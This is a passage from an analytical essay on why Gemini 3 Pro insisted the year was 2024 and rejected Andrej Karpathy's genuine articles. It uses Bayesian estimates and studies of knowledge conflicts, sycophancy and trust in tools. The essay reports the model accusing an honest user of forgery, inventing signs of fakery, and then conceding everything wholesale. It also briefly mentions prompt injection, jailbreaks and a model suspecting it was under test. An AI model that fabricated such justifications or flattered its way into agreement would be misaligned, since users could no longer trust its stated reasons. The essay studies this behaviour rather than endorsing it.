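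The line about the year may not have existed when Karpathy tested Gemini 3 Pro. Schmid (2025) published *Gemini 3 Prompting*, which gives advice for Pro, on 19 November, two days after Karpathy's conversation. Google's guide shares much of its wording, including most of a template that begins "You are Gemini 3", but *Gemini 3 Prompting* contains nothing about dates. This suggests that Google added the line later, perhaps for Flash, though it is weak evidence of when Google noticed a problem.

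The tip also concerns only how the model searches, not whether it believes the date. A model that assumes it is 2024 may search for "best laptops 2024" and find old pages, which seem to confirm its mistake. Willison has compared system prompts to warning signs, which usually exist because somebody once did what they forbid. By that reasoning, Flash had been using the wrong year in its searches even when the prompt gave the date. This would explain why Google tells the model to use the provided date and then reminds it of the year.

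For Flash, Google also suggests adding the sentence "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025." Google gives the same cutoff for Pro.

Google Cloud has a separate guide for Gemini 3 models in general, with a warning closer to what happened to Karpathy. If a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". Google's example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional, so the warning is about invented scenarios and doesn't mention dates. But a true statement about the present can also conflict with a model's training data, and a model that relies on that data will get the year wrong.

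For invented scenarios, Google recommends telling the model to treat the supplied text as "the absolute limit of truth" and everything else as untruthful. With that instruction and a date in the prompt, Gemini 3 might well have accepted that the year was 2025. But the instruction is unsuitable for ordinary conversation, because the model would also have had to ignore everything else it knew.

### Comparing the remedies

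Putting the date in the system prompt takes only a few words and usually gives a model the right answer when someone asks what day it is. Experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues showed that it often doesn't change the year implied by the model's grammar. It also gives the model no information about what has happened since its cutoff, and the model may not believe the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes a reasoning trace in which the model took the stated date of 12 February 2026 as further evidence that it was being tested.

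If the prompt gives the model's knowledge cutoff as well as the current date, the model can work out how much time it has missed. Otherwise it has to estimate its own cutoff, and most models guess too early. Anthropic gives Claude both dates. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, the cutoff for reliable knowledge is the end of January 2026. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date. Claude should also avoid agreeing with or denying claims about later events, because it can't check them without search, and should tell the user that a search tool is available.

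If Gemini 3 had followed instructions like these, it could have told Karpathy that it was unable to verify his articles and suggested turning on search, which he had forgotten to do. But a real article is evidence even if the model can't verify it, and a model that follows such instructions too strictly may tell the user only that it can't be sure.

A stated cutoff can also cause confusion when users of Claude's apps switch models partway through a conversation, because the conversation may then contain two different cutoffs. In its prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns the model that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate.

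Some developers write recent events into the prompt. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about US export controls. The controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July. Both events happened after Claude's training data ended. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that Claude "knows about them only from this notice" and instructed it to confirm the events if a user asks. Without the notice, Claude might have denied that the suspension happened, much as Gemini 3 denied that Karpathy's articles were real. Anthropic also lists its newest models in the prompt so that Claude has grounds to accept that they exist.

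This works well for a few events that users are likely to ask about, but no developer can list everything that has happened since the cutoff. Notices can also become outdated, and Anthropic tells Claude to check for newer information where it can. A notice about export controls would not have helped Karpathy, who was showing the model articles he had chosen.

Search covers far more, and it is the only one of these remedies known to have worked in Karpathy's case. If Google had turned it on by default, the argument might have ended much sooner. But search only helps if the model uses it, and a model is unlikely to look up the year when it is already confident of the answer. Anthropic may have been trying to address a similar problem in Claude Opus 4.7, since elvec1o's copy of the prompt has a new section near the top called "search_first". Searching also takes time, and some companies run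 models without internet access. Even when a search succeeds, the model can doubt the results, as one user of Gemini 3 in the coding tool Cursor reported.

All of these remedies depend on a developer or user remembering to provide something. In case they forget, a developer could train a model to assume that a good deal of time has passed since its cutoff unless the prompt gives a date. The fine-tuning experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues show that developers can set the year a model gives when asked. But a fixed year from training becomes outdated just as a fixed date in a prompt does, so the model would have to learn to count forward from its cutoff.

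The prompts used in post-training may make this harder. If developers put the real date in those prompts, every date the model sees after release will be later than any it saw in training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models may be sensitive to small changes in the system prompt because developers keep it the same throughout post-training. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B six different system prompts, its accuracy varied about as much as it had when they changed the date.

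Developers could instead use many different dates in training, including some well after the cutoff. In the closest experiment so far, Zahran and colleagues fine-tuned models on 64 examples and changed only the date in the prompt. They detected no difference in how the models behaved, but developers would use far more than 64 examples in post-training. They also did not test whether the models became more willing to accept a new date.

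## What a calibrated model should have concluded

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies, so about 90% of the statements it gives a 90% chance turn out to be true. No model without a search tool or a date in its prompt could have determined the date on 17 November 2025. But a well-calibrated model with Gemini 3's training would have given a very low probability to the year still being 2024, even before Karpathy showed it any articles.

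### Working out the date from the cutoff

A model with a January 2025 cutoff cannot be running in 2024, because its training data includes text that did not exist then. The latest event a model knows about sets the earliest possible date for the conversation but does not limit how late it could be.

The likely date is later still. Developers spend months on post-training and testing before they release a model, and people then use it for a year or more. The table shows the delay before release for nine models, counted from the end of the cutoff month and rounded to whole months.

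| Model | Cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | February 2024 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | February 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | June 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
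| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 |

Most of the cutoffs come from the developers' pages: Google's *Gemini models*, OpenAI's *GPT-5* and *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. The two Fable pages also give release dates, and TechTarget gives both dates for GPT-4o. The release dates for Claude Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.5 come from the model identifiers and may be slightly earlier than the launches. The remaining release dates come from Google Cloud, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pęzik and colleagues recorded a cutoff of June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would make its delay seven months.

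Gemini 3 Pro's own delay was about ten months, as long as any in the table.

How long a model stays in use varies more. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after a year and Claude Haiku 3 after 25 months, according to its *Model deprecations*. When it retired Opus 3 in January 2026, that model's training data was more than two years old. Google Cloud kept each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 12 months and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 16.

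These figures are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose a new model's delay is equally likely to be any of the nine in the table, that the model then stays in service for 16 months, and that a conversation is equally likely to happen at any time in those months. The probability of each year then depends on the model's estimate of when its training data ended.

| Assumed end of training data | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
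|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0% | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| July 2024 | 6% | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| December 2023 | 44% | 54% | 1% | 0% |

With the correct cutoff, 2024 is impossible and 2026 is more likely than 2025, though the comparison between 2025 and 2026 depends on the assumptions. If the model stays in service for only 12 months, the two years are about equally likely. People may also use a model most when it is new, which would favour 2025.

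The lower rows matter because models usually place their own cutoffs too early. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its cutoff as July 2024, and a model working from that date should still have given 2024 only a 6% chance. Even a model that placed its cutoff at the end of 2023, more than a year too early, should have given 2025 a slightly higher chance than 2024.

Gemini 3 could not have known most of these dates, because they are later than its training data. But Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o both came out about six months after their cutoffs, and people were writing about both models throughout 2024. With the same delay and a cutoff of July 2024, Gemini 3 would have been released at the end of January 2025, so a conversation with a user in 2024 would already have been unlikely.

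*Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, gives 9 March 2026 as the planned shutdown date for the first version of Gemini 3 Pro, less than four months after its release. About 40% of that period was in 2025 and 60% in 2026. This split matches the estimate closely by luck, because the actual delay was longer than most in the table and the actual service life was much shorter than 16 months.

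Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data was even more out of date at release than Gemini 3 Pro's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for its limitations, which include the January 2025 cutoff. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so a model that had learned from Karpathy's exchange to answer "2025" would still have given users the wrong year.

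A single cutoff date can also hide large differences between subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Only the latest knowledge matters for working out the date. If the model knows of one event in March 2026, it cannot be running in 2025, even if it knows little else from after January 2025.

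### An illustrative calculation

Karpathy's articles and images gave the model much more evidence about the current date than its training cutoff did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much they should have changed the model's estimate. The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured them for Gemini 3.

Suppose that the year is either 2024 or 2025. Let p be the model's prior for 2025, meaning the probability it gives to that year before it considers the evidence. Let f be the probability that, if the year is 2024, the user is faking everything. If the year is 2025, the user can simply show the model real articles, so the example treats convincing material as certain in that case. The probability of 2025 after the model has seen the material is then

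p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the result is about 17%. The evidence has made 2025 about seventeen times more likely, but the model should still conclude that it is probably 2024. With p = 0.9 and the same f, the result is over 99%. Both cases assume the same articles and the same suspicion of the user, so the results differ only because of the starting probability, p.

The deployment estimate supports the higher prior. Even with the mistaken cutoff of July 2024, 2025 was about twelve times as likely as 2024, so p is about 0.93 if those are the only two years considered.

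Sending more material would have done little to overcome a low prior, because all of it came through Karpathy. A user who has forged one article can forge another, so a second article is about as likely to appear if the user is forging them as if the user is honest. If each article had come from a separate source with an independent one-in-twenty chance of being fake, three articles would have raised the probability of 2025 from 1% to 99%. Forging more material does take work, so it helps a little. If twenty more images reduced f from 5% to 4%, the probability of 2025 would rise from 17% to 20%.

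A search is different because the user does not choose the results. A forger in 2024 would also need to control the search tool. If a forger could manage that only once in a thousand cases, the search results would raise the probability that the year was 2025 from 17% to 99.5%. This may be why the model changed its mind so suddenly, although Karpathy's account doesn't show how it weighed the evidence. A user can forge a screenshot without controlling the search tool, which explains how a screenshot of Google results could fail to convince the model when a search succeeded, even if both showed the same pages.

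Search results are much weaker evidence of the date if the model considers that its whole environment may be a simulation. A developer testing the model can fake the user, the articles and the search tool together. Suppose there is a 2% chance of this if the year is 2024.

| Evidence considered | p = 0.01 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| The user's material | 17% | 99.4% |
| The user's material and a search | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
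| The same, allowing for a simulation | 34% | 99.8% |

With the low prior, more searches effectively cannot raise the probability above 34%, because the simulation would produce those results too. With the high prior, the possibility of a simulation makes almost no difference.

The conclusion "this is 2024" also does not follow from "this is a test". Developers can test only a model that exists, and a model trained on text from January 2025 could not have existed in 2024. A test might give the model a false date later than the real one, but the real date would still be 2025 at the earliest. Gemini 3 could have correctly suspected that Karpathy was testing it and still have accepted the year he gave.

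### How auxiliary hypotheses protect a belief

Philosophers of science have long studied this problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, the physicist knows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all beliefs, from geography to logic. He held that any belief can survive any observation if its holder changes enough other beliefs.

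*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses this argument to explain why people hold on to beliefs that the evidence seems to contradict. The supporting assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses. In the dispute with Karpathy, the model's central belief was that the year was 2024, and the auxiliary hypothesis was that his articles were genuine. They could not both be true, so the model had to give up one.

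Gershman takes a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for how the blame should be divided. Let h be the central belief, a the auxiliary hypothesis and d the evidence that contradicts the two together. Then

P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h)).

Here P(h) is the prior for the central belief, and P(a|h) is the probability that the auxiliary hypothesis is true if the central belief is true. For the sceptical model in the example, these are 0.99 and 0.95. The formula is the earlier calculation in different notation, so it gives the same probabilities after the evidence, 83% for 2024 and 17% for 2025.

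The probability that Karpathy was faking rises too, from about 5% to 83%. A model that starts out almost certain that the year is 2024 should therefore conclude that he was very likely faking, even if it initially assigned a low probability to users doing so.

Gershman argues that this kind of resistance is not irrational in itself. In 1845, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

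Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way about Neptune and Vulcan, so his reasoning alone could not show which planet existed. Astronomers confirmed Neptune by finding it with a telescope. Similarly, Gemini 3 could reasonably consider forgery, but it then needed a check that did not depend on Karpathy or on its own opinion of his pictures. Some observers reported seeing Vulcan because people who expect to see something sometimes report that they have, and Gemini 3 may have found its "dead giveaways" in the same way.

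Some auxiliary hypotheses protect a belief much better than others. Someone who claims one news report is false still has to explain the next one. Gershman gives the example of politicians who call the whole press "fake news" and so undermine trust in the entire "measurement device". Gemini 3's claim that Karpathy was using generative AI worked the same way, since it could explain away every article he had sent and any he might send later.

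Contrary evidence can even strengthen a belief. In an experiment that Gershman describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group came away more convinced of its original view. Later work showed that this can follow from Bayes' rule if readers suspect researchers of bias, because an unwelcome study then looks like more evidence of bias. Similarly, a model that suspects someone of forging articles to mislead it about the date could take a tenth article as evidence that the forger is determined.

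People also produce such explanations readily when someone asks for them. In the first experiment of *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, 119 participants formed a view, received information that conflicted with it and had to explain the conflict. Each new article Karpathy showed Gemini 3 may have similarly prompted it to produce another explanation. Gemini 3 may have picked up this habit from the human writing it was trained on, but this is speculation.

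Gershman claims only that a rational reasoner could behave this way. Whether people are rational when they resist evidence is an open question, and motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings.

### The case for the model's caution

Some of Gemini 3's suspicion was sensible. Users do forge evidence, and they have more reason to try it on an AI model than on most people. Someone might claim that regulators have since approved a dangerous drug, or that a law against what they are asking for no longer applies, and support the claim with an invented article. Google DeepMind names vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to act against its safety training, as one of the main risks of Gemini 3 Pro. A model that believed any document a user pasted would be easy to jailbreak.

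Convincing fakes were also easy to make by then, though this is a weaker reason for suspicion than it looks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, an image generator, dated 20 November 2025, three days after the conversation. But the model's hypothesis was that a user in 2024 had made the fakes with the tools of 2024. If the pictures were too good for those tools, that was evidence of a later date.

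The 5% estimate for f may also be too low. Most people never try to prove to a chatbot what year it is, and those who do probably include many who are playing with it or testing it, as Karpathy was. Suppose half of the people who presented such material in 2024 would have been faking it. With the low prior, the probability of 2025 is only 2%, and the model's refusal looks reasonable. With a prior of 0.9, the probability is still 95%. A model can therefore give little weight to users' evidence and still get the year right, if it starts with a sensible estimate of when it is likely to be running.

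The opposite estimate is also defensible. To fool a model in 2024, someone would have had to invent a year of news, write encyclopedia entries about it and make matching pictures, for little reward. If only one person in a thousand would do this, the probability that the year is 2025 is 91%, even with a prior of 1%.

The model could have accepted that the year was 2025 and still doubted the articles Karpathy showed it. The year was likely on other grounds, but a particular article about a company or an election might have been false. Keeping those doubts would also have protected the model against most of the tricks that caution is meant to prevent, because a plausible date does not make a forged article about a drug more reliable.

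The consequences of each possible mistake also matter. If the model had wrongly accepted that the year was 2025, it might have said something odd about a future that had not happened. Instead, it wrongly rejected the date, accused an honest user of deception and dismissed accurate information. When the stakes are this low and the model can't check the date, it can reasonably use the one the user gives and say that it is doing so. A dangerous request would justify more resistance, but the model could refuse it without disputing the year.

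### Where the reasoning went wrong

The most likely source of the error is the prior. To still assign 99% probability to 2024 after seeing Karpathy's material, with f at 5%, a model would have needed a prior for 2025 of about one in 2,000. Release schedules don't support a figure that low, but a model could easily arrive at it by treating the end of its training data as the present. An article dated 2025 would then appear to come from the future, and the model would treat it as almost certainly fake.

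The problem might also have started in the system prompt, if Karpathy was right that he had been given a stale one. Suppose the model initially put a 90% probability on the year being 2025, and its prompt then gave a date in 2024. Suppose also that prompts give a 2024 date 90% of the time when the year is 2024, and 2% of the time when it is 2025 and somebody forgot to update them. The probability of 2025 then falls from 90% to 17%. This would excuse the model's first reply, but Karpathy's material should then have raised the probability to 80%.

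That calculation also assumes that the model was unsure whether its data reached 2025. If it recalled any event from January 2025, it could have concluded that the date in the prompt was wrong. Prompts that nobody updates contain dates that are too early, and almost never too late, so a model should generally treat an old date in its prompt as the earliest possible date.

Overestimating the chance of forgery could have had the same effect as a low prior. If the model started at 1% for 2025 and the evidence did not move it at all, then f must have been 1, meaning that every user in 2024 who showed it such material would have been faking. That is an unreasonably bleak view of users, but hidden instructions could have pushed the estimate up. In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, people searched for gold in two mines. They learned less from finding rocks when told that a bandit sometimes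 swapped the gold for rocks than when told that a tycoon sometimes added gold. If Gemini 3's prompt warned it about tricksters, the model had a reason to discount what Karpathy showed it.

Karpathy's account doesn't let us distinguish a low prior for the true year from a high estimate of the chance of forgery, because both lead to the same refusal. Researchers could distinguish them by asking a model how probable each year is before showing it any evidence.

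The invented giveaways are a different kind of mistake, and harder to defend. A detail in a picture is evidence of forgery only if it appears more often in fake pictures than in real ones. Gemini 3 found supposed giveaways in genuine thumbnails and Wikipedia entries, so its method produced false alarms. Counting them as evidence would also have been circular, because the model's belief in forgery had led it to find them. Suppose it found three and took each to be five times as likely in a fake. Together they would have reduced the probability that the year was 2025 from 17% to less than 0.2%, well below the 1% it started with.

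Alternatively, the model may have settled on its refusal first and produced the giveaways afterwards to justify it. They would still have misled the user, who sees only the stated reasons.

An episode from physics suggests how to test this. In the 1920s, as Gershman recounts, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen that Ernest Rutherford's assistants, in similar experiments, could not see. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, settled the dispute by having Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could have been hitting it. They reported just as many flashes. The equivalent test for a language model would be to show it genuine photographs from well before its cutoff, tell it they come from next year, and count the signs of fakery it reports.

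## How models respond to evidence against what they learned

Language models sometimes change their answers more than Bayes' rule warrants and sometimes less. In experiments, they abandon fairly confident answers because of weak advice, but they also hold on to an answer more firmly when they can see that they gave it. Both tendencies may have played a part in Karpathy's conversation with Gemini 3, which argued at length and then conceded everything.

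There is some theoretical reason to expect models to handle such evidence better. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a proof that an ideal predictor trained on a certain kind of artificial text can learn from its prompt in a way that amounts to Bayesian updating. But the proof relies on assumptions about that text and does not cover ordinary prompts, so only experiments can show how well a commercial model updates.

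### Advice that contradicts the model's answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave each model advice supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed with the model, contradicted it or gave no answer. They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

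After contrary advice, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 85.0% when it was hidden. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence rose even though it had received no new information.

To test whether the model was just copying its earlier answer without processing the question again, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, an easy task that it always got right. They then replaced its visible first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it wasn't just copying. In the remaining quarter of cases, it endorsed a wrong answer that appeared to be its own, sometimes with advice that supported the mistake.

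Contrary advice also had too much influence. On a question with two options, a Bayesian reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Someone who is 90% sure and hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should end up 79% sure and keep their answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually kept that answer only if it was far more confident than this rule requires.

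| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which a Bayesian keeps the answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on such a question provides no information, yet Gemma usually deferred to one unless it was at least 77% sure of its own answer. As its confidence rose past each of these thresholds, Gemma went abruptly from switching its answer most of the time to rarely switching.

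Across all levels of accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. When Gemma's first answer was visible, contrary advice still had twice the effect it should have, after the researchers adjusted for the confidence boost from seeing that answer. The boost and the overreaction to contrary advice partly cancelled out, leaving the model slightly too confident.

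OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see those answers. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

When Karpathy showed Gemini 3 his second article, the conversation already contained its refusal to accept the first. Gemini 3 could see whole paragraphs of its own argument, which may have had a stronger effect than the single letter Gemma could see. If so, the same articles might have worked better in a new conversation, before the model had written anything about the year. But this bias cannot explain the first refusal, or why the search succeeded even though the earlier refusals were presumably still in the conversation.

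### Documents that contradict what the model learned

Karpathy showed Gemini 3 articles and pictures as well as telling it the date. When text in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) repeats the standard example, a prompt with the false statement that London is the capital of France, followed by a question asking for the capital.

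*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, used more believable errors. A language model wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article. The test kept only the 86 questions that all five of its models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so each document contradicted an answer the models usually gave.

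On multiple-choice questions, the models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases, and only about a third of their answers mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later and lighter model in the same family as Gemini 3 Pro, behaved more like the two models with public weights, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models resisted false claims much better on FaithEval, an older set of questions in which those claims are more obvious.

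In a second experiment, the researchers put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models nearly always pointed out a problem with the least plausible documents, but did so only about a quarter of the time with the most plausible ones. All five models showed this pattern to some degree.

Plausibility may explain why Gemini 3 was much harder to persuade than the models in these tests. A false claim about health can fit with everything else a model has learned. But an article from late 2025 looks impossible to a model that believes it is still 2024, so the more strongly Karpathy's evidence proved the date, the less plausible it would have looked.

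Models were right to resist Luo and colleagues' documents, which were all false, but Gemini 3 was wrong to resist Karpathy's, which were real. The contradiction alone doesn't distinguish these cases, since a forgery and a report of recent news both conflict with what the model learned in training. The distinction depends on whether the fact could have changed since the model's cutoff, as the holder of a political office may well have but the capital of France probably hasn't.

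Earlier studies had mixed results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often kept to facts they had memorised, even when the prompt contradicted them. According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), "Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth" (Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that models could accept outside evidence that contradicted their memory if it was coherent. "ClashEval" (Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more likely to adopt a document's claim when they were less confident in their own answer and when the claim was closer to the truth. The newer studies support both points and add that a model may notice a conflict without mentioning it.

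ConflictBank is a 2024 collection of 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. According to *MillStone* (2025), its makers found that models are more sensitive to conflicts of time or logic, such as dates in an impossible order, than to plain misinformation. An article dated after what the model takes to be the present is a conflict of this kind. They also found that larger models favour whichever evidence comes last. This preference could have helped the search convince Gemini 3, since the search came last, but each of Karpathy's articles was also the latest evidence when he sent it.

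### Why models both give in and resist

Language models are better known for sycophancy than for stubbornness. At least one early reviewer of Gemini 3 Pro complained that it was too willing to flatter users and reverse itself. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the conversation in which the model kept accusing its user of forgery.

Yielding to contradiction and resisting it are easier to reconcile if a model has no general tendency to agree or disagree. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma did both, depending on how confident it was. When an adviser with 70% accuracy contradicted it, Gemma usually changed its answer if it was 90% sure and usually kept it if it was 98% sure. Users would see the same model as spineless in the first case and obstinate in the second, even though the advice was the same.

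If Gemini 3 worked similarly, it must have been very confident about the year. People mostly test sycophancy by disputing a model's answer to a question, and the model is often not certain of that answer. The current year is different because almost all the text a model has read treats some earlier year as the present, and none of it treats a later year that way. So a model may be more confident about the date than about facts it has much better reason to believe.

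An abrupt threshold would also fit how the argument ended. Evidence that raised the probability of 2025 without crossing the threshold would have had no visible effect, so Karpathy would have seen repeated refusals until something crossed it and the model switched completely. However, Gemma's thresholds come from comparing many separate questions, and that experiment didn't test presenting evidence piece by piece in a single conversation.

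Gemini 3's apology may have been partly sycophantic. The model told Karpathy "You were right about everything," though a search can confirm the year without confirming that every picture is real. His pictures were real, so the concession did no harm, but a user who had mixed a few forgeries with genuine articles might have got the same blanket approval.

The way a user presents a claim matters too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how nine models responded to wrong answers to arithmetic problems when the user presented them as a plain assertion, with some hedging, or as the reading of an instrument. The wording made a considerable difference, and the models gave an answer more weight when the user described how they had calculated it. In Karpathy's case, simply saying "it is 2025" might have been less effective than explaining where each article came from.

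### Trust in tools and trust in users

The same experiment offers the best evidence that models accept claims from tools more readily than from users. The researchers used the same wrong number throughout and changed only its supposed source. All nine models adopted the number more often, and gave less weight to their own answer, when the prompt attributed the number to a tool rather than the user. It made little difference whether the prompt called the tool a calculator, a Python program or something else.

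The models could not verify where the number had come from, so they were responding to the label. This matches Karpathy's experience fairly well, since Gemini 3 rejected the image search results he supplied and accepted what its own search tool returned.

Bayes' rule also supports giving search results more weight, because users can't easily forge them. The arithmetic experiment doesn't show whether models trust tools out of learned habit or because they judge well who could have tampered with the evidence.

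*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases in which models tried to solve maths problems with tools. Between 40% and 60% of the cases that ended in a wrong answer contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the tool's output. In over half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning.

A sample of wrong answers is skewed, because a model that overrides a correct calculation will usually get the answer wrong. The models had also worked towards their own conclusion before the tool contradicted it, so they may have been sticking to what they had already written. If so, commitment to an answer can outweigh trust in a tool. Gemini 3 had also committed to an answer but still accepted the search results, which suggests that they were particularly persuasive or numerous.

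How readily a model accepts a tool's output also varies between versions. In the arithmetic study, the earlier of two models of the same size mostly accepted whatever the tool returned, while the later one checked it. A developer can therefore change this behavior, on purpose or as a side effect of other training.

Developers have a reason to make models trust tool output less. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents, hoping that a model will obey them. Security researchers therefore recommend treating tool output as untrusted. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) found that models with tools available were on average less likely to follow planted instructions in a tool's text than in the chat.

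This need not contradict the arithmetic results, because following an instruction is different from believing a fact. A sensible model could refuse a web page's instruction to send an email and still believe the page's report of who won an election. Training a model to resist planted instructions could conceivably also make it suspicious of any document, which would help explain why Gemini 3 distrusted the articles Karpathy showed it. It would not explain why the model trusted its search results, since attackers plant most of these instructions in web pages.

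Gemini 3 plausibly accepted the date after searching because it trusts tools more than users, but this is unproven. A direct test would give it the same pages in two separate conversations, once as a user's message and once as search results. If it accepted only the search results, the source would be the reason. If it accepted or rejected both, the reason would have to be the content or quantity of what the search returned.

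### Answering without knowing

A model without a date in its prompt lacks the information to tell what year it is, and it could answer "I don't know" before anyone presents evidence. On a broad test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro almost never gave that kind of answer.

Two days before Gemini 3's release, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, since it is better to decline than to be wrong.

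The researchers call one of the scores the hallucination rate. If i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined, the rate is

i / (p + i + a).

The testing company Artificial Analysis ran its benchmark on Gemini 3 Pro when the model was released. Among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer, despite its instructions.

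The 88% rate does not mean that 88% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were wrong. The model also had the highest accuracy of any model at the time. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from March 2026, when the rate for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was 91%. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
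|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 42% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than its predecessor because it had learned more facts. When it lacked the right answer, it was no more likely to say so instead of giving a wrong one. Many other models gave wrong answers in this situation at similar rates, including GPT-5 at 82%. The rate was about 25% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had learned far fewer facts.

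The most informative comparison is with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind based on Gemini 3 Pro. The two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave little more than half as many wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. So a model can learn to guess less without learning more facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the habit of guessing to tests that give credit for right answers but don't penalize wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question.

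Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have lowered the rate much further, to 4%, the lowest of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version has half as many questions, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. The figure therefore isn't strictly comparable with the 88%, but the change of questions is unlikely to account for such a large fall. The tiny LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions, so a low rate is a sign of restraint rather than knowledge.

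A tendency to guess would explain why a model with no date in its prompt states a year with confidence, but it explains the rest of Karpathy's conversation less well. The benchmark consists of single questions with no follow-up, so it can't show whether a model defends its wrong answers. A model that guesses readily might also give up its guesses easily, as Gemma did when it was unsure. The questions also concern obscure facts, whereas the year a model takes to be current appears in millions of its training documents, so Gemini 4 may not show the same restraint about the date that it showed about coal coke.

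### The invented giveaways

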